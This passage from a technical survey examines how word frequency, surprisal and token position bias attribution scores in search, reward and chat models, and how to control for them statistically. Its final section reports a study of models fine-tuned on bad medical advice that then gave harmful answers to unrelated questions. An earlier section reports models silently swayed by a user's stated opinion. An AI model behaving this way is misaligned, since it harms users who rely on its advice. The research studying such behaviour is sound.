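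Formal and colleagues also found that the link between rarity and importance became less direct for the rarest words. One explanation they give is that their model re-ranked documents that BM25 had already selected. If nearly all of these contain "shingles", deleting the word from the query hardly changes their order. Another is that other words in the query can match the rare word in the documents. In "the symptoms of shingles", the token "of" mostly matched "shingles" because the vector for "of" also encoded its context. A rare word can therefore get a low deletion score even though the model uses its meaning.

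### A circuit that resembles BM25

More direct evidence comes from interventions inside a model. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a small 12-layer search model of the BERT type. It is a cross-encoder, meaning that it reads the query and the document together and outputs a relevance score. They used path patching, which measures how much one part of a network affects another along a direct route:

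1. Run the model on a query and a document such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and store all activations.
2. Run it again with one more relevant word at the end of the document, such as "Quebec" or "Toronto".
3. Return to the original document, but insert one attention head's output from the second run. Keep the other heads fixed and record how the receiving part changes.
4. Run the original document once more with only that change to the receiving part, and measure the effect on the relevance score.

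Lu and colleagues first looked for attention heads that directly affect the relevance score, and found four near the end of the network. Each raised the score by more than 30 per cent, both for repeated words and for words of similar meaning. They then worked backwards from these four and found two heads that pass information between query tokens, and 13 earlier heads that match query words with document words. When they replaced the output of these 13 heads with its average, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

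Path patching traced how the model matches words, while the separate evidence for IDF weighting comes from correlations. In three of the four final heads, attention to a query token correlated with its IDF at 0.78 to 0.88. The fourth mostly attended to common tokens. Lu and colleagues then split the embedding table into components and found that the largest correlated with IDF at −0.71.

The researchers edited this component to test whether the model uses it. For the query "computer science department number", they created one document that repeated "computer" and another that repeated "science". Editing the value for "computer" to make the word seem rarer raised the first document's score, and the opposite edit lowered it, although both effects reversed slightly over part of the range. This is causal evidence that the component controls a word's importance. It is less certain that the component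 encodes IDF specifically, because IDF and plain frequency rank words almost identically, and documents that repeat one word are very different from normal text.

A linear formula using only these parts predicted the model's scores with a median correlation of 0.84 across 12 datasets, compared with 0.46 for BM25. But the formula ranked documents less well than BM25 (0.43 against 0.50 on a standard measure of ranking quality), so it leaves out something that affects the ranking.

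When an auditor explains this model's output, rare query words should score highly. Correcting the scores for frequency would leave part of what the model does out of the explanation.

### Reward models prefer common words

The reward models from the first section depend on frequency in the opposite direction. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as a one-word answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

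Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which could explain a preference for common words when the question asks for something good. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the number of models with a significant preference for common words fell from ten to two for the "best" thing and from eight to five for the "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for the "worst". Sentiment therefore explains much of the preference under the positive questions, but not under the negative one.

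This preference concerns the reward, not the size of an attribution score. If a model gives "soup" a higher reward than "bisque" only because "soup" is more common, a faithful signed score would be lower for "bisque" than for "soup". An auditor who ranks words by the absolute value of their scores could still find "bisque" at the top, and might conclude that the model favours rare words even though it penalises them.

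### Does reasoning depend on frequency?

Encoders and search models have a good reason to use rarity, but how often a number is written should not affect arithmetic, because 23 × 18 is always 414. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured how the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, varied with the frequency of numbers in its public training data, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 per cent of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, average accuracy was 88 per cent and the gap was 17 points.

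Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and the gap may instead arise because common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The gap vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, but accuracy on that task reached 100 per cent, which left no room for a gap. For the same reason, simple arithmetic is a poor test of whether frequency affects today's much more accurate models.

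Another early result concerns how likely the answer is, rather than how common the input is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, using the same simple cipher rule, decoded text correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

Newer work tests questions where the most frequent option may not be the correct one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) kept multiple-choice questions fixed and varied how famous the wrong answers were, measured by Wikipedia page views. Accuracy changed a great deal. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous answer, Marie de' Medici.

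Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of things, such as the lengths of two rivers, and to give each value separately. The models' direct comparisons were less accurate than comparisons based on their own numbers would have been. In a sample balanced so that the possible cues varied independently, accuracy was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the larger item was also the more popular one. The order of the two names had a larger effect, with a ratio of almost 2 in one small model.

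Larger models followed their own numbers more often, especially when those numbers were accurate or far apart. Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 points more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. But this reasoning is poor evidence of how they decided, because they often appeared to settle on an answer before giving any numbers.

These are correlations in finished models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data. They trained small models on ordinary text plus a small share of sentences comparing countries, and checked at each stage which cue best predicted the answers. At first the models chose the country they had seen more often, then they chose by position in the question, and finally by the correct value. When the researchers selected text that mentions all countries about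 equally often, the first phase became much weaker. This is evidence that word frequency causes the early preference for countries seen more often, although selecting different text also changes the topics it covers.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. At its earliest public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine in which the correct answer is the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. By the end of the main training phase, the correct comparison had replaced frequency as the best predictor in many but not all versions. In the small models, Chan and colleagues found that some of the frequency effect remained, with higher accuracy when the correct country was the more common one.

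Word frequencies can also affect scores on whole benchmarks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on documents selected to bring the training text's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. Accuracy on these benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit by which the match improved, while four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The selected documents probably also contain more of the relevant facts, so the gain may not come from the word frequencies themselves.

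### Why the choice can be a false one

For some tasks, a model can reasonably take word frequency into account. Countries that texts mention more often tend to be larger, and Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between mentions and area, both on a logarithmic scale. A model with only a vague estimate of two countries' areas would therefore benefit from letting frequency influence its guess. It would be wrong about France and Brazil, since the training data mentions France three times as often although Brazil is 15 times as large. The results of Lehmann and colleagues are consistent with this, because the larger models relied on surface cues mainly when their own numerical estimates were unreliable.

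*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. This frequency affects how well the model learns the fact, but the model need not use it as a cue when answering. Even an entirely faithful attribution score for the prompt may therefore not reveal the effect.

None of these studies of accuracy computed attribution scores, so they don't show that rare words score higher when models reason. Whether a dependence on frequency is a fault depends on the task. A search model should give an applicant's unusual surname a lot of weight when someone is looking for that person's file. If a model gives the surname that much weight when ranking applicants for a job, the attribution score may be just as accurate, and the auditor has found a problem with the model.

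## High scores on common tokens in decoder models

Encoders and search models, which are built to compare texts, most clearly give more weight to rare words. Chatbots are decoders, which generate text from left to right, so each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) traced how a user's suggestion influenced two such models. Many of the highest scores went to indentation, line breaks and punctuation, some of the most common tokens in a chatbot's responses.

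### Scoring the effect of a suggestion

Each prompt described an ethical dilemma from someone's life and asked whether that person was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user first said they thought the person was. This remark lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent in a small Gemma 4 model, and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent in a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the remark in only 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek, so reading the responses would often not reveal the remark's influence.

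Im and colleagues looked for that influence inside the models:

1. They took a finished response and ran it after both versions of the prompt. The response was the same each time, so any difference in the predicted next tokens came from the suggestion.
2. They trained a small network, the edit module, to add a vector to the model's activation at each token, just after the middle layer. The aim was to make a model that had not seen the suggestion predict as if it had, and the reverse.
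3. They used integrated gradients to score the added vectors, going from no edits to the full edits.

If $\ell(z)$ is the KL divergence that remains between the edited predictions and the target predictions, the scores divide up the improvement

$$U(z) = \ell(0) - \ell(z)$$

among the edits $z$. These are therefore scores on internal edits, not on raw input words. A high score for an indentation token means that changing the vector at that position, halfway through the network, helps to reproduce the effect of the suggestion. It doesn't mean that deleting the indentation would change the answer. The scores also cover only what the module can reproduce, which for DeepSeek was 47.8 per cent of the original divergence.

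### Common tokens among the top scores

For each prompt and response, Im and colleagues took the 5 per cent of tokens with the largest absolute scores. They listed the ten token types that appeared there most often. For some of these, the table shows how many of the token's occurrences were in the top 5 per cent. A dash means the token was not on that model's list.

| Token | Gemma (%) | DeepSeek (%) |
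|---|---|---|
| four spaces | 29.5 | – |
| two line breaks | 23.1 | – |
| two asterisks (bold type) | 23.3 | – |
| wrong | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| author | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| in | 11.2 | 16.2 |
| the | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| full stop | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| comma | – | 4.3 |

Common tokens have an advantage in such a list. A token that occurs 100 times and reaches the top group at the chance rate of 5 per cent appears there five times, while a word that occurs once can appear there only once. The percentages are more informative than the list. The four-space token reaches the top group about six times as often as chance would predict, but "the" is only a little above chance, and full stops and commas are close to chance.

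Even the small excess for "the" may come from the question. The question and its answer options contain "the" six times, along with "author", "in" and "wrong", and their tokens often scored high. In the rest of the text, "the" could score high no more often than expected by chance.

Im and colleagues found that some very common tokens regularly get top scores. An auditor who relies on a word frequency list could miss this, because lists compiled from subtitles or newspapers have no entry for indentation. Im and colleagues did not compare scores with token frequency, so their results don't show whether common tokens score higher than rare ones on average.

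### Testing the edits and the original models

To check the scores, Im and colleagues removed single edits and measured how much worse the module reproduced the suggestion's effect. In each response, they tested the five edits with the largest absolute scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Using the edit's size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores reflect more than size. RelP, another attribution method, gave 0.18 and 0.16.

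The choice of edits makes these correlations higher than they would be over all tokens. If the five high-scoring edits all had larger effects than the five random ones, the correlation would average 0.76 even if the scores ordered the edits within each group at random. When Im and colleagues tested every token in ten responses, the correlations were lower, which they attribute to noise among the many scores near zero. The scores are therefore better at finding a few influential edits than at ranking all of them.

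The edits could also work through a mechanism that the original model does not use. To test this, Im and colleagues ran the original models without the module and used activation patching, which here meant replacing the activations at chosen tokens with those from the other version of the prompt. In Gemma, where the filler was line breaks and indentation, patching only the filler tokens reduced the divergence by 11.4 per cent. In DeepSeek, patching only the question reduced it by 11.3 per cent. Patching both the filler and the question reduced it by 16.2 per cent in Gemma and 19.3 per cent in DeepSeek. These reductions were about 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as those from patching the same number of random tokens.

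This is good evidence that the original models use these positions, but more than 80 per cent of the divergence remained. It also provides little evidence about "the", because the researchers patched that word only where it was part of the question.

### Why a common token can matter

By the later layers, the vector at a token's position contains information about the text before it. In the restaurant review, the vector at "not" can't contain anything about "good", which comes later. The full stop is the first position where the vector can contain information about the whole sentence, so it is a convenient place to store the review's sentiment.

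A simple example shows how this separates internal scores from input scores. Suppose the answer depends only on the vector at the full stop, which is

$$h = 2x_{\text{not}} + 3x_{\text{good}} + 0.1x_{\text{stop}}$$

with every input equal to 1. An internal score gives the full stop's position all 5.1 points. Gradient times input gives "not" 2, "good" 3 and the full stop 0.1. Both results are correct, because the first shows where the model keeps the information and the second shows which words it came from.

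Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found this kind of storage in Pythia, a family of open models. In one of their stories, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. They kept the attention weights fixed and replaced the vectors that attention reads with vectors from a story with the opposite preferences. This reduced the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" by 38 per cent when done at the phrases before the commas, and by 37 per cent when done at the two commas alone.

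The punctuation mattered more when more text followed each phrase. In versions with full stops instead of commas, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. When the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used tokens with no meaning. They asked DeepSeek V3 to solve problems such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death, and did not let it write out any reasoning. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent to about 72 per cent when they put 100 to 500 filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer.

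They then took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the stored attention vectors at 100 dots from the first prompt to the second. The answer to the first question rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions for the second, and in 13 per cent of cases the model gave that answer. The dots were the same in both prompts, so their frequency can't explain the change. However, filler didn't help a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters do addition.

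Hiding a word's position from the model and deleting the word can therefore have very different effects. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave models four solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. When they blocked attention from the new case to the examples' content words, the average accuracy of a 33-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 81.6 to 80.1 per cent. When they deleted those words instead, it fell to 70.4 per cent. The model used the content words mostly indirectly, through punctuation and labels such as "Answer:" that already carried information from them.

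Other evidence shows that the vectors of common tokens hold information about the preceding text, but not that the model uses it. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. This worked best for determiners (such as "the") and punctuation, and worst for nouns. Deleting articles from the prompts lowered Llama 3's accuracy on an exam benchmark from 43.0 to 41.5 per cent, but made almost no difference on a test with long texts (38.8 and 38.9 per cent). The small drop on the exam benchmark could come from the damaged grammar.

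The importance of punctuation also varies between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models on logic puzzles and set activations to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model could still solve the puzzles when they zeroed the activations of everything except full stops and question marks, but failed when they zeroed only those of full stops and question marks. The same was true in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in no layer of a Gemma model. Both were older than the models Im and colleagues studied.

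### Attention sinks

A common token can also receive a lot of attention without carrying useful information. The weights of an attention head must add up to 1, so they have to go to some tokens even when none are relevant. Tokens that receive this spare weight are called attention sinks, and the sink is usually the first token of the text. In a decoder, that token can't hold information about the rest of the prompt, because it can't attend to later tokens.

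Like BERT's separating marker, a sink can get a high weight but contribute little if its vector is short. Tigges and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, and the commas in their stories still ranked high.

Swapping a token's activation between prompts is a more reliable way to tell storage from a sink than setting it to zero. Removing a sink can disrupt the model even if the sink contained no information about the text, because the spare attention has to go elsewhere. If a token stores information, swapping its activation should move the output towards the other prompt. When Chauhan and colleagues swapped the vector at a prompt's first full stop, the DeepSeek model answered according to the other prompt about 60 per cent of the time at layer 4, compared with about 20 per cent in the layers around it. Gemma hardly responded to the swap. Im and colleagues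 also swapped activations in their patching experiments, so the line breaks and indentation they tested were not acting merely as sinks.

### Position as a rival explanation

A token's position in the text can affect its score as much as its identity. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested this on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to four billion parameters. The models looked up entries in a list or answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each of 12 tokens in a prompt, the researchers tried two random replacements of a similar kind and averaged the absolute change in the output. This average is close to the definition of causal reliance, although random replacements are not always plausible.

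The effects of these replacements were almost unrelated to token position, but attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. Its ranking in Llama was less strict but still favoured early tokens.

Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, and scores each token by how much could flow from it to the answer. In a decoder model, a token's flow can pass only through its own position and later ones. Suppose that in the last layer the answer position takes 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of its input from three earlier tokens and 0.5 from itself. The first token's flow can use all of these connections, so its limit is 1.0. The second token's flow can't use the first connection, so its limit is 0.7. In the same way, the third token's limit is 0.6 and the answer position's is 0.5. Whatever the weights, a later token can't have a higher limit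 than an earlier one. In one of the Qwen3 models, the scores exactly equaled the limits calculated this way.

Position can therefore create a correlation with frequency, or hide one. Suppose the scores for the nine words of the restaurant review fall steadily from the first word to the last. The rank correlation between score and frequency is then −0.04. Moving "at the hotel" to the front raises it to 0.26, so common words now seem to score higher, although the words, their frequencies and the meaning of the sentence have not changed.

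Jin and colleagues propose scoring only the best single route from a token to the answer. If $c$ is the strength of a step, their score is

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{P}\sum_{\text{steps of } P} \frac{1}{c}\Big)^{-1}$$

where $P$ is any route from token $s$ to the answer. One weak step makes the sum large, so many weak routes no longer add up to a high score. RIFT correlated with the replacement effects at 0.52 to 0.68. On the list tasks, gradient times input reached only 0.18 to 0.33. Much of RIFT's success there came from separating the relevant entries from the rest, since simply marking those entries gave 0.65 to 0.70. All the prompts were short, and all the answers were single tokens.

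Gradient-based scores depend on position too. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window through texts so that every word occupied every position. They measured how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction through each layer of four decoders, including Phi-2 and Llama 3. The profiles were almost the same for ordinary and scrambled texts, with correlations above 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity in later layers, where a shared peak at the last word can produce them even if two profiles disagree about the other nine positions. The peak grew with depth, and in the final layer almost all the weight fell on the word just before the prediction.

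Word type still mattered, since function words depended more on being near the end of the window, while content words kept more of their weight at the start.

In the study of spoken stories by Rahimi and colleagues, interjections scored highest and prepositions lowest after averaging over positions. Nouns and adjectives mostly scored above function words, but adverbs and numerals scored nearly as low as function words. This ranking doesn't simply follow rarity, since interjections include very common spoken words such as "oh". Content words may also score higher partly because the scores of word pieces are added together. These scores are for input words, so they can favour nouns even if the model stores what it has learned from those nouns at the next full stop.

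## Statistical controls for rarity

Word frequency can affect attribution scores through the scoring formula, the embeddings or the model's own behavior, and word length and position can have similar effects. An auditor with scores for many words can hold some of these factors constant and test whether the scores still carry information about the model. Psychologists who study reading have worked on almost the same problem for decades. People read rare words slowly, but rare words are also long and hard to predict, so it is unclear which of these properties slows readers down.

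### Splitting surprisal into frequency and context

A word's surprisal depends partly on how rare the word is and partly on what precedes it. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the contribution of the context $c$, by comparing the word's probability there with its probability in the corpus:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2\frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w)} = \underbrace{-\log_2 p(w)}_{\text{self-information}} - \underbrace{\big(-\log_2 p(w \mid c)\big)}_{\text{surprisal}}$$

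Surprisal is therefore self-information minus PMI. In the restaurant corpus, "bisque" has a probability of 1/2,048 overall and 1/2 after "lobster", so it is 1,024 times as likely there. Its PMI is 10 bits, and its surprisal is 11 − 10 = 1 bit. "Hotel" has a self-information of 8 bits but is only eight times as likely after "the", so its surprisal is still 5 bits. PMI is negative when the context makes a word less likely than usual. If "the" followed another "the" with a probability of 1/256, its PMI would be −4 bits and its surprisal 8 bits, twice its self-information of 4 bits.

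Separating self-information from surprisal can help an auditor find the source of a frequency effect. A token has the same input embedding in every context, so an effect of embedding length should follow self-information. The upper limit on scores that average over replacement words follows surprisal. If "bisque" still scores high where the context makes it easy to guess, its surprisal can't be the reason.

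A linear regression can use only two of the three quantities, because any two of them determine the third. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, point out that frequency and surprisal together predict exactly as well as frequency and PMI. Suppose a score rises by 0.2 for each bit of self-information $I$ and by 0.3 for each bit of surprisal $S$. Then

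$$0.2\,I + 0.3\,S = 0.5\,I - 0.3\,\mathrm{PMI}$$

"Bisque" has a score of 2.5 on both sides, but the effect of frequency is 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. An auditor who reports the effect of frequency "after controlling for context" therefore has to say which measure of context they used.

### Does frequency matter beyond predictability?

Shain (2024), in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, uses "beer" and "cauldron" to show how a word's frequency can differ from its predictability. "Cauldron" is rarer than "beer" and harder to read after "She purchased a", but it is more predictable after "She stirred the boiling". According to one theory, frequency matters only because rare words are hard to predict when the context doesn't help, so a good measure of surprisal would explain the whole frequency effect. According to a rival theory, rare words also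 take longer to retrieve from memory, whatever the context.

Testing this is difficult because researchers can only estimate predictability. If the estimate is poor, adding frequency to a regression may improve the fit just by correcting the estimate. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, worked out how large this correction should be. They mixed their language model's log-probabilities with log frequency and found that the mixture predicted newspaper text best when frequency had a weight of only 0.02.

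They then fitted a regression to 289,726 gaze durations from ten people who read newspaper editorials. The coefficients were −12.40 for log frequency and −3.05 for log-probability in context, which implies a weight for frequency of

$$\frac{12.40}{12.40 + 3.05} = 0.80$$

This is 40 times the weight that a correction would need, so a poor estimate of predictability is an unlikely explanation. A word's probability given only the previous one or two words also had more weight than a correction would need (0.39 and 0.44, against 0.07 and 0.08). The evidence for the one-word version is weaker because its effect was no longer significant in a more flexible regression.

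The choice of regression can reverse the conclusion. *A large-scale study of the effects of word frequency and predictability* (Shain, 2019) found no effect of frequency beyond predictability in three datasets, including the one Goodkind and Bicknell used. Shain's 2024 study covered six datasets with more than 2.2 million reading events, took surprisal from GPT-2, and used a regression that doesn't assume straight-line effects. It found separate effects of frequency and predictability, with little sign that one altered the other. The 2019 study estimated predictability from at most four preceding words. Such estimates are closer to plain frequency, which may be why the study found no further effect of frequency.

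The language model that supplies the surprisal also matters. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, compared 25 models with 70 million to 66 billion parameters on four English datasets. Surprisal from the larger models generally predicted reading times less well, and the decline was steepest among the rarest fifth of words. Larger models predict these words so accurately that the words have low surprisal, and the regression then underestimates how long people look at them. In the Pythia models, the fit to reading times was best after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and got worse as the models became better at predicting rare words. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that the larger models' poorer fit is not caused by their having seen the test texts during training.

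Surprisal from a small model therefore reflects word frequency more than surprisal from a large model does. Two auditors who control for surprisal with different models may remove quite different amounts of the frequency effect, so they should also include frequency as a separate predictor. Unlike psychologists, auditors can read a word's probability directly from the model they are studying instead of estimating it with another model.

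### How much does context add?

Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, analysed 46,442 fixation times from 45 Chilean readers, using surprisal from the multilingual model mGPT. The effects below are in standard deviations of log fixation time per standard deviation of the predictor.

| Source of word frequencies | Length | Surprisal | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EsPal, a general database of Spanish words | 0.27 | 0.087 | −0.066 |
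| SUBTLEX-ESP, film subtitles | 0.25 | 0.087 | −0.090 |

Word length had by far the largest effect. Surprisal had a larger effect than frequency when frequency came from one list and a slightly smaller effect when it came from the other, although the two lists correlate at 0.95. When mGPT could use only the three preceding words, the effect of surprisal fell to 0.050 but did not disappear.

The same kind of control can also make a correlation disappear. Portillo López compared surprisal from three models with the age at which Spanish-speaking children learn 225 nouns. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so children tended to learn less predictable nouns later. But once the regression included frequency and length, surprisal added at most 1.1 per cent to the variance explained, and none of the increases was statistically reliable. Less predictable nouns tended to be rarer, and most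 of the link between surprisal and age of learning overlapped with that of frequency.

Opedal and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the role of context in reading. They used mGPT and eye-tracking data in 11 languages, and removed from surprisal everything that a straight line could predict from frequency. With both variables measured from their means, the new predictor is

$$S^{\perp} = S - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I)}\, I$$

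Statisticians call this residualising. Opedal and colleagues found that $S^{\perp}$ explained much less of the variance in reading times than ordinary surprisal did, although the regression as a whole predicted equally well with either measure.

Suppose, for example, that reading time rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of self-information and by 0.2 for each standard deviation of surprisal, and that the two predictors correlate at 0.5. Together they explain 19 per cent of the variance in reading time, but part of this is shared between them, and the researcher has to decide how to divide the shared part.

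| Treatment of the shared part | Explained by frequency (%) | Explained by surprisal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to frequency | 16 | 3 |
| All of it goes to surprisal | 7 | 12 |
| Average of the two | 11 | 8 |

Residualising surprisal credits frequency with everything the two predictors explain in common, which moves the analysis from the bottom row to the top one. Surprisal's share falls from 8 to 3 per cent only because of this reassignment. Opedal and colleagues ran a more informative test. They credited the whole shared part to surprisal, and frequency still explained more than surprisal in most languages.

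The studies disagree about how much context adds. In Shain's 2019 analysis, frequency explained nothing beyond what predictability already explained. Portillo López found that the two had effects of similar size, and Opedal and colleagues found that context mattered much less than frequency in every language except Korean. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. In the invented example, the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2 look similar, but the shares of variance could be 16 and 3 per cent. The studies also used different readers and regressions, and Portillo López counted rereading while Opedal and colleagues counted only the first pass over each word. Frequency's own effect is fairly well established, but there is no agreed figure for how much context contributes.

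Errors in preparing the data can also change a study's conclusions. Portillo López corrected the first version of the Spanish study, mainly because of a tokenisation mistake in computing surprisal, and one conclusion changed. Opedal and colleagues also corrected their preprocessing, but their conclusions stayed the same.

### Partial correlations for attribution scores

An auditor has an advantage that reading researchers lack, because the auditor can intervene on the model. Suppose the auditor has three numbers for each of many words: its attribution score, its log frequency, and its ablation effect, which is how much the output changes when the auditor removes or neutralises the word. The invented correlations are:

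| | Ablation effect | Log frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Ablation effect | | −0.50 |

A correlation of 0.50 between scores and ablation effects looks encouraging. But a list of word frequencies predicts the ablation effects just as well, without any attribution method. The partial correlation shows what the scores add among equally common words:

$$\frac{0.50 - (-0.60)(-0.50)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} = \frac{0.20}{0.69} \approx 0.29$$

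The product in the numerator, 0.30, is the correlation we would expect if the scores and ablation effects were related only through frequency. The scores therefore carry some information beyond frequency, but not much. Adding them to a regression of ablation effects on frequency raises the explained variance from 25 to 31 per cent.

The auditor can also hold the ablation effect constant and correlate the score with frequency:

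$$\frac{-0.60 - (0.50)(-0.50)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} = \frac{-0.35}{0.75} \approx -0.47$$

Among words with the same effect on the output, the rarer ones still tend to get higher scores, which is what a frequency artefact would look like. A method's scores can be both useful and biased in this way, so an auditor who tests for only one could easily miss the other.

Residualising gives the same two numbers. To get the first, the auditor fits one straight line predicting the scores from log frequency and another predicting the ablation effects, then correlates the residuals. The auditor can easily add other predictors, such as word length, number of word pieces, position and part of speech.

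A simpler method is stratification, which compares only words of similar frequency. In the restaurant review, "not" and "hotel" each occur 64 times in the corpus, and "good" and "at" each occur 128 times. If the model relies on the reviewer's opinion, "not" should outscore "hotel" and "good" should outscore "at". Stratification doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between score and frequency, but it needs many words, because narrow frequency bands contain few words and wide ones still mix common words with rare ones.

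All these controls describe groups of words, so they can show that an attribution method tends to overrate rare words, but not whether it has overrated "bisque" in this prompt.

### TAME: scores on training tokens

*TAME* applies stratification and residualising to scores from two real models. The researchers started with a Llama model of eight billion parameters that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The fine-tuning had also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each of 409,330 tokens in the training responses, the score is the rise in log-probability that the fine-tuning caused:

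$$s = \log p_{\text{after}}(w \mid c) - \log p_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)$$

Since no probability can exceed 1, a token's score can't be greater than its surprisal before fine-tuning. Predictable tokens therefore can't score high, so the correlation of 0.68 between scores and surprisal probably comes partly from the formula.

The researchers listed words that can make advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". In Llama, these words made up 5.3 per cent of the tokens but 12.9 per cent of the total score within the top-scoring 1 per cent. Medical terms made up 2.9 per cent of the tokens but only 0.44 per cent of that score. In a Qwen model with the same kind of fine-tuning, the certainty words were overrepresented by a similar factor (2.6, compared with 2.4 in Llama).

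But the certainty words might have scored high only because they were hard to predict. To check this, the researchers grouped the tokens into five bands by surprisal. Within each band, they divided the certainty words' share of the top-scoring tokens by their share of all tokens. A ratio of 2 means certainty words are twice as common among the top-scoring tokens as in the whole band.

| Scores | Lowest surprisal | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest surprisal | Median |
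|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Llama, residualised | 1.76 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| Llama, centred | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.10 |

For the residualised scores, the researchers standardised the scores within ten narrower bands of surprisal. For the centred scores, they subtracted each response's average score.

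Surprisal clearly does not explain the whole pattern in Llama. The researchers conclude that it explains most of the pattern in Qwen, as the median of 1.10 suggests. The figures for the separate bands make this contrast between the models less sharp, because Qwen's certainty words were still overrepresented 1.59 times in the two bands with the highest surprisal. If most top-scoring tokens are in those two bands, as the correlation with surprisal suggests, the median gives too much weight to the other bands.

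The word list is also rough. It includes "no", "not" and "should", so part of the pattern could come from negation or from the way people phrase advice.

The researchers then tested whether the high-scoring tokens caused the misbehaviour. They fine-tuned smaller models on the same text but left some tokens out of the training loss. The models still read these tokens as context but did not learn to produce them. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and another model judged the answers.

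| Tokens left out of the loss | Misaligned answers, Llama (%) | Misaligned answers, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| A random 40 per cent | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| The top-scoring 40 per cent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Leaving out the top-scoring tokens almost eliminated the misaligned answers in both models, even though surprisal largely explained the certainty words in Qwen. The scores can therefore be useful for choosing tokens even when a description of those tokens mostly describes their rarity.

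The random selection matched the top-scoring one in the number of tokens but not in their surprisal. Surprising tokens contribute most to the loss, so leaving out the top scorers also removed much more of what the model could learn from. Perhaps leaving out any selection of equally surprising tokens would have had a similar effect. There is some evidence that the models still learned the medical content. Compared with leaving out the random selection, leaving out the top scorers made Llama's perplexity 3.7 times higher on certainty words but only 1.3 times higher on medical terms. This evidence is inconclusive because the top-scoring selection included few of the medical terms.

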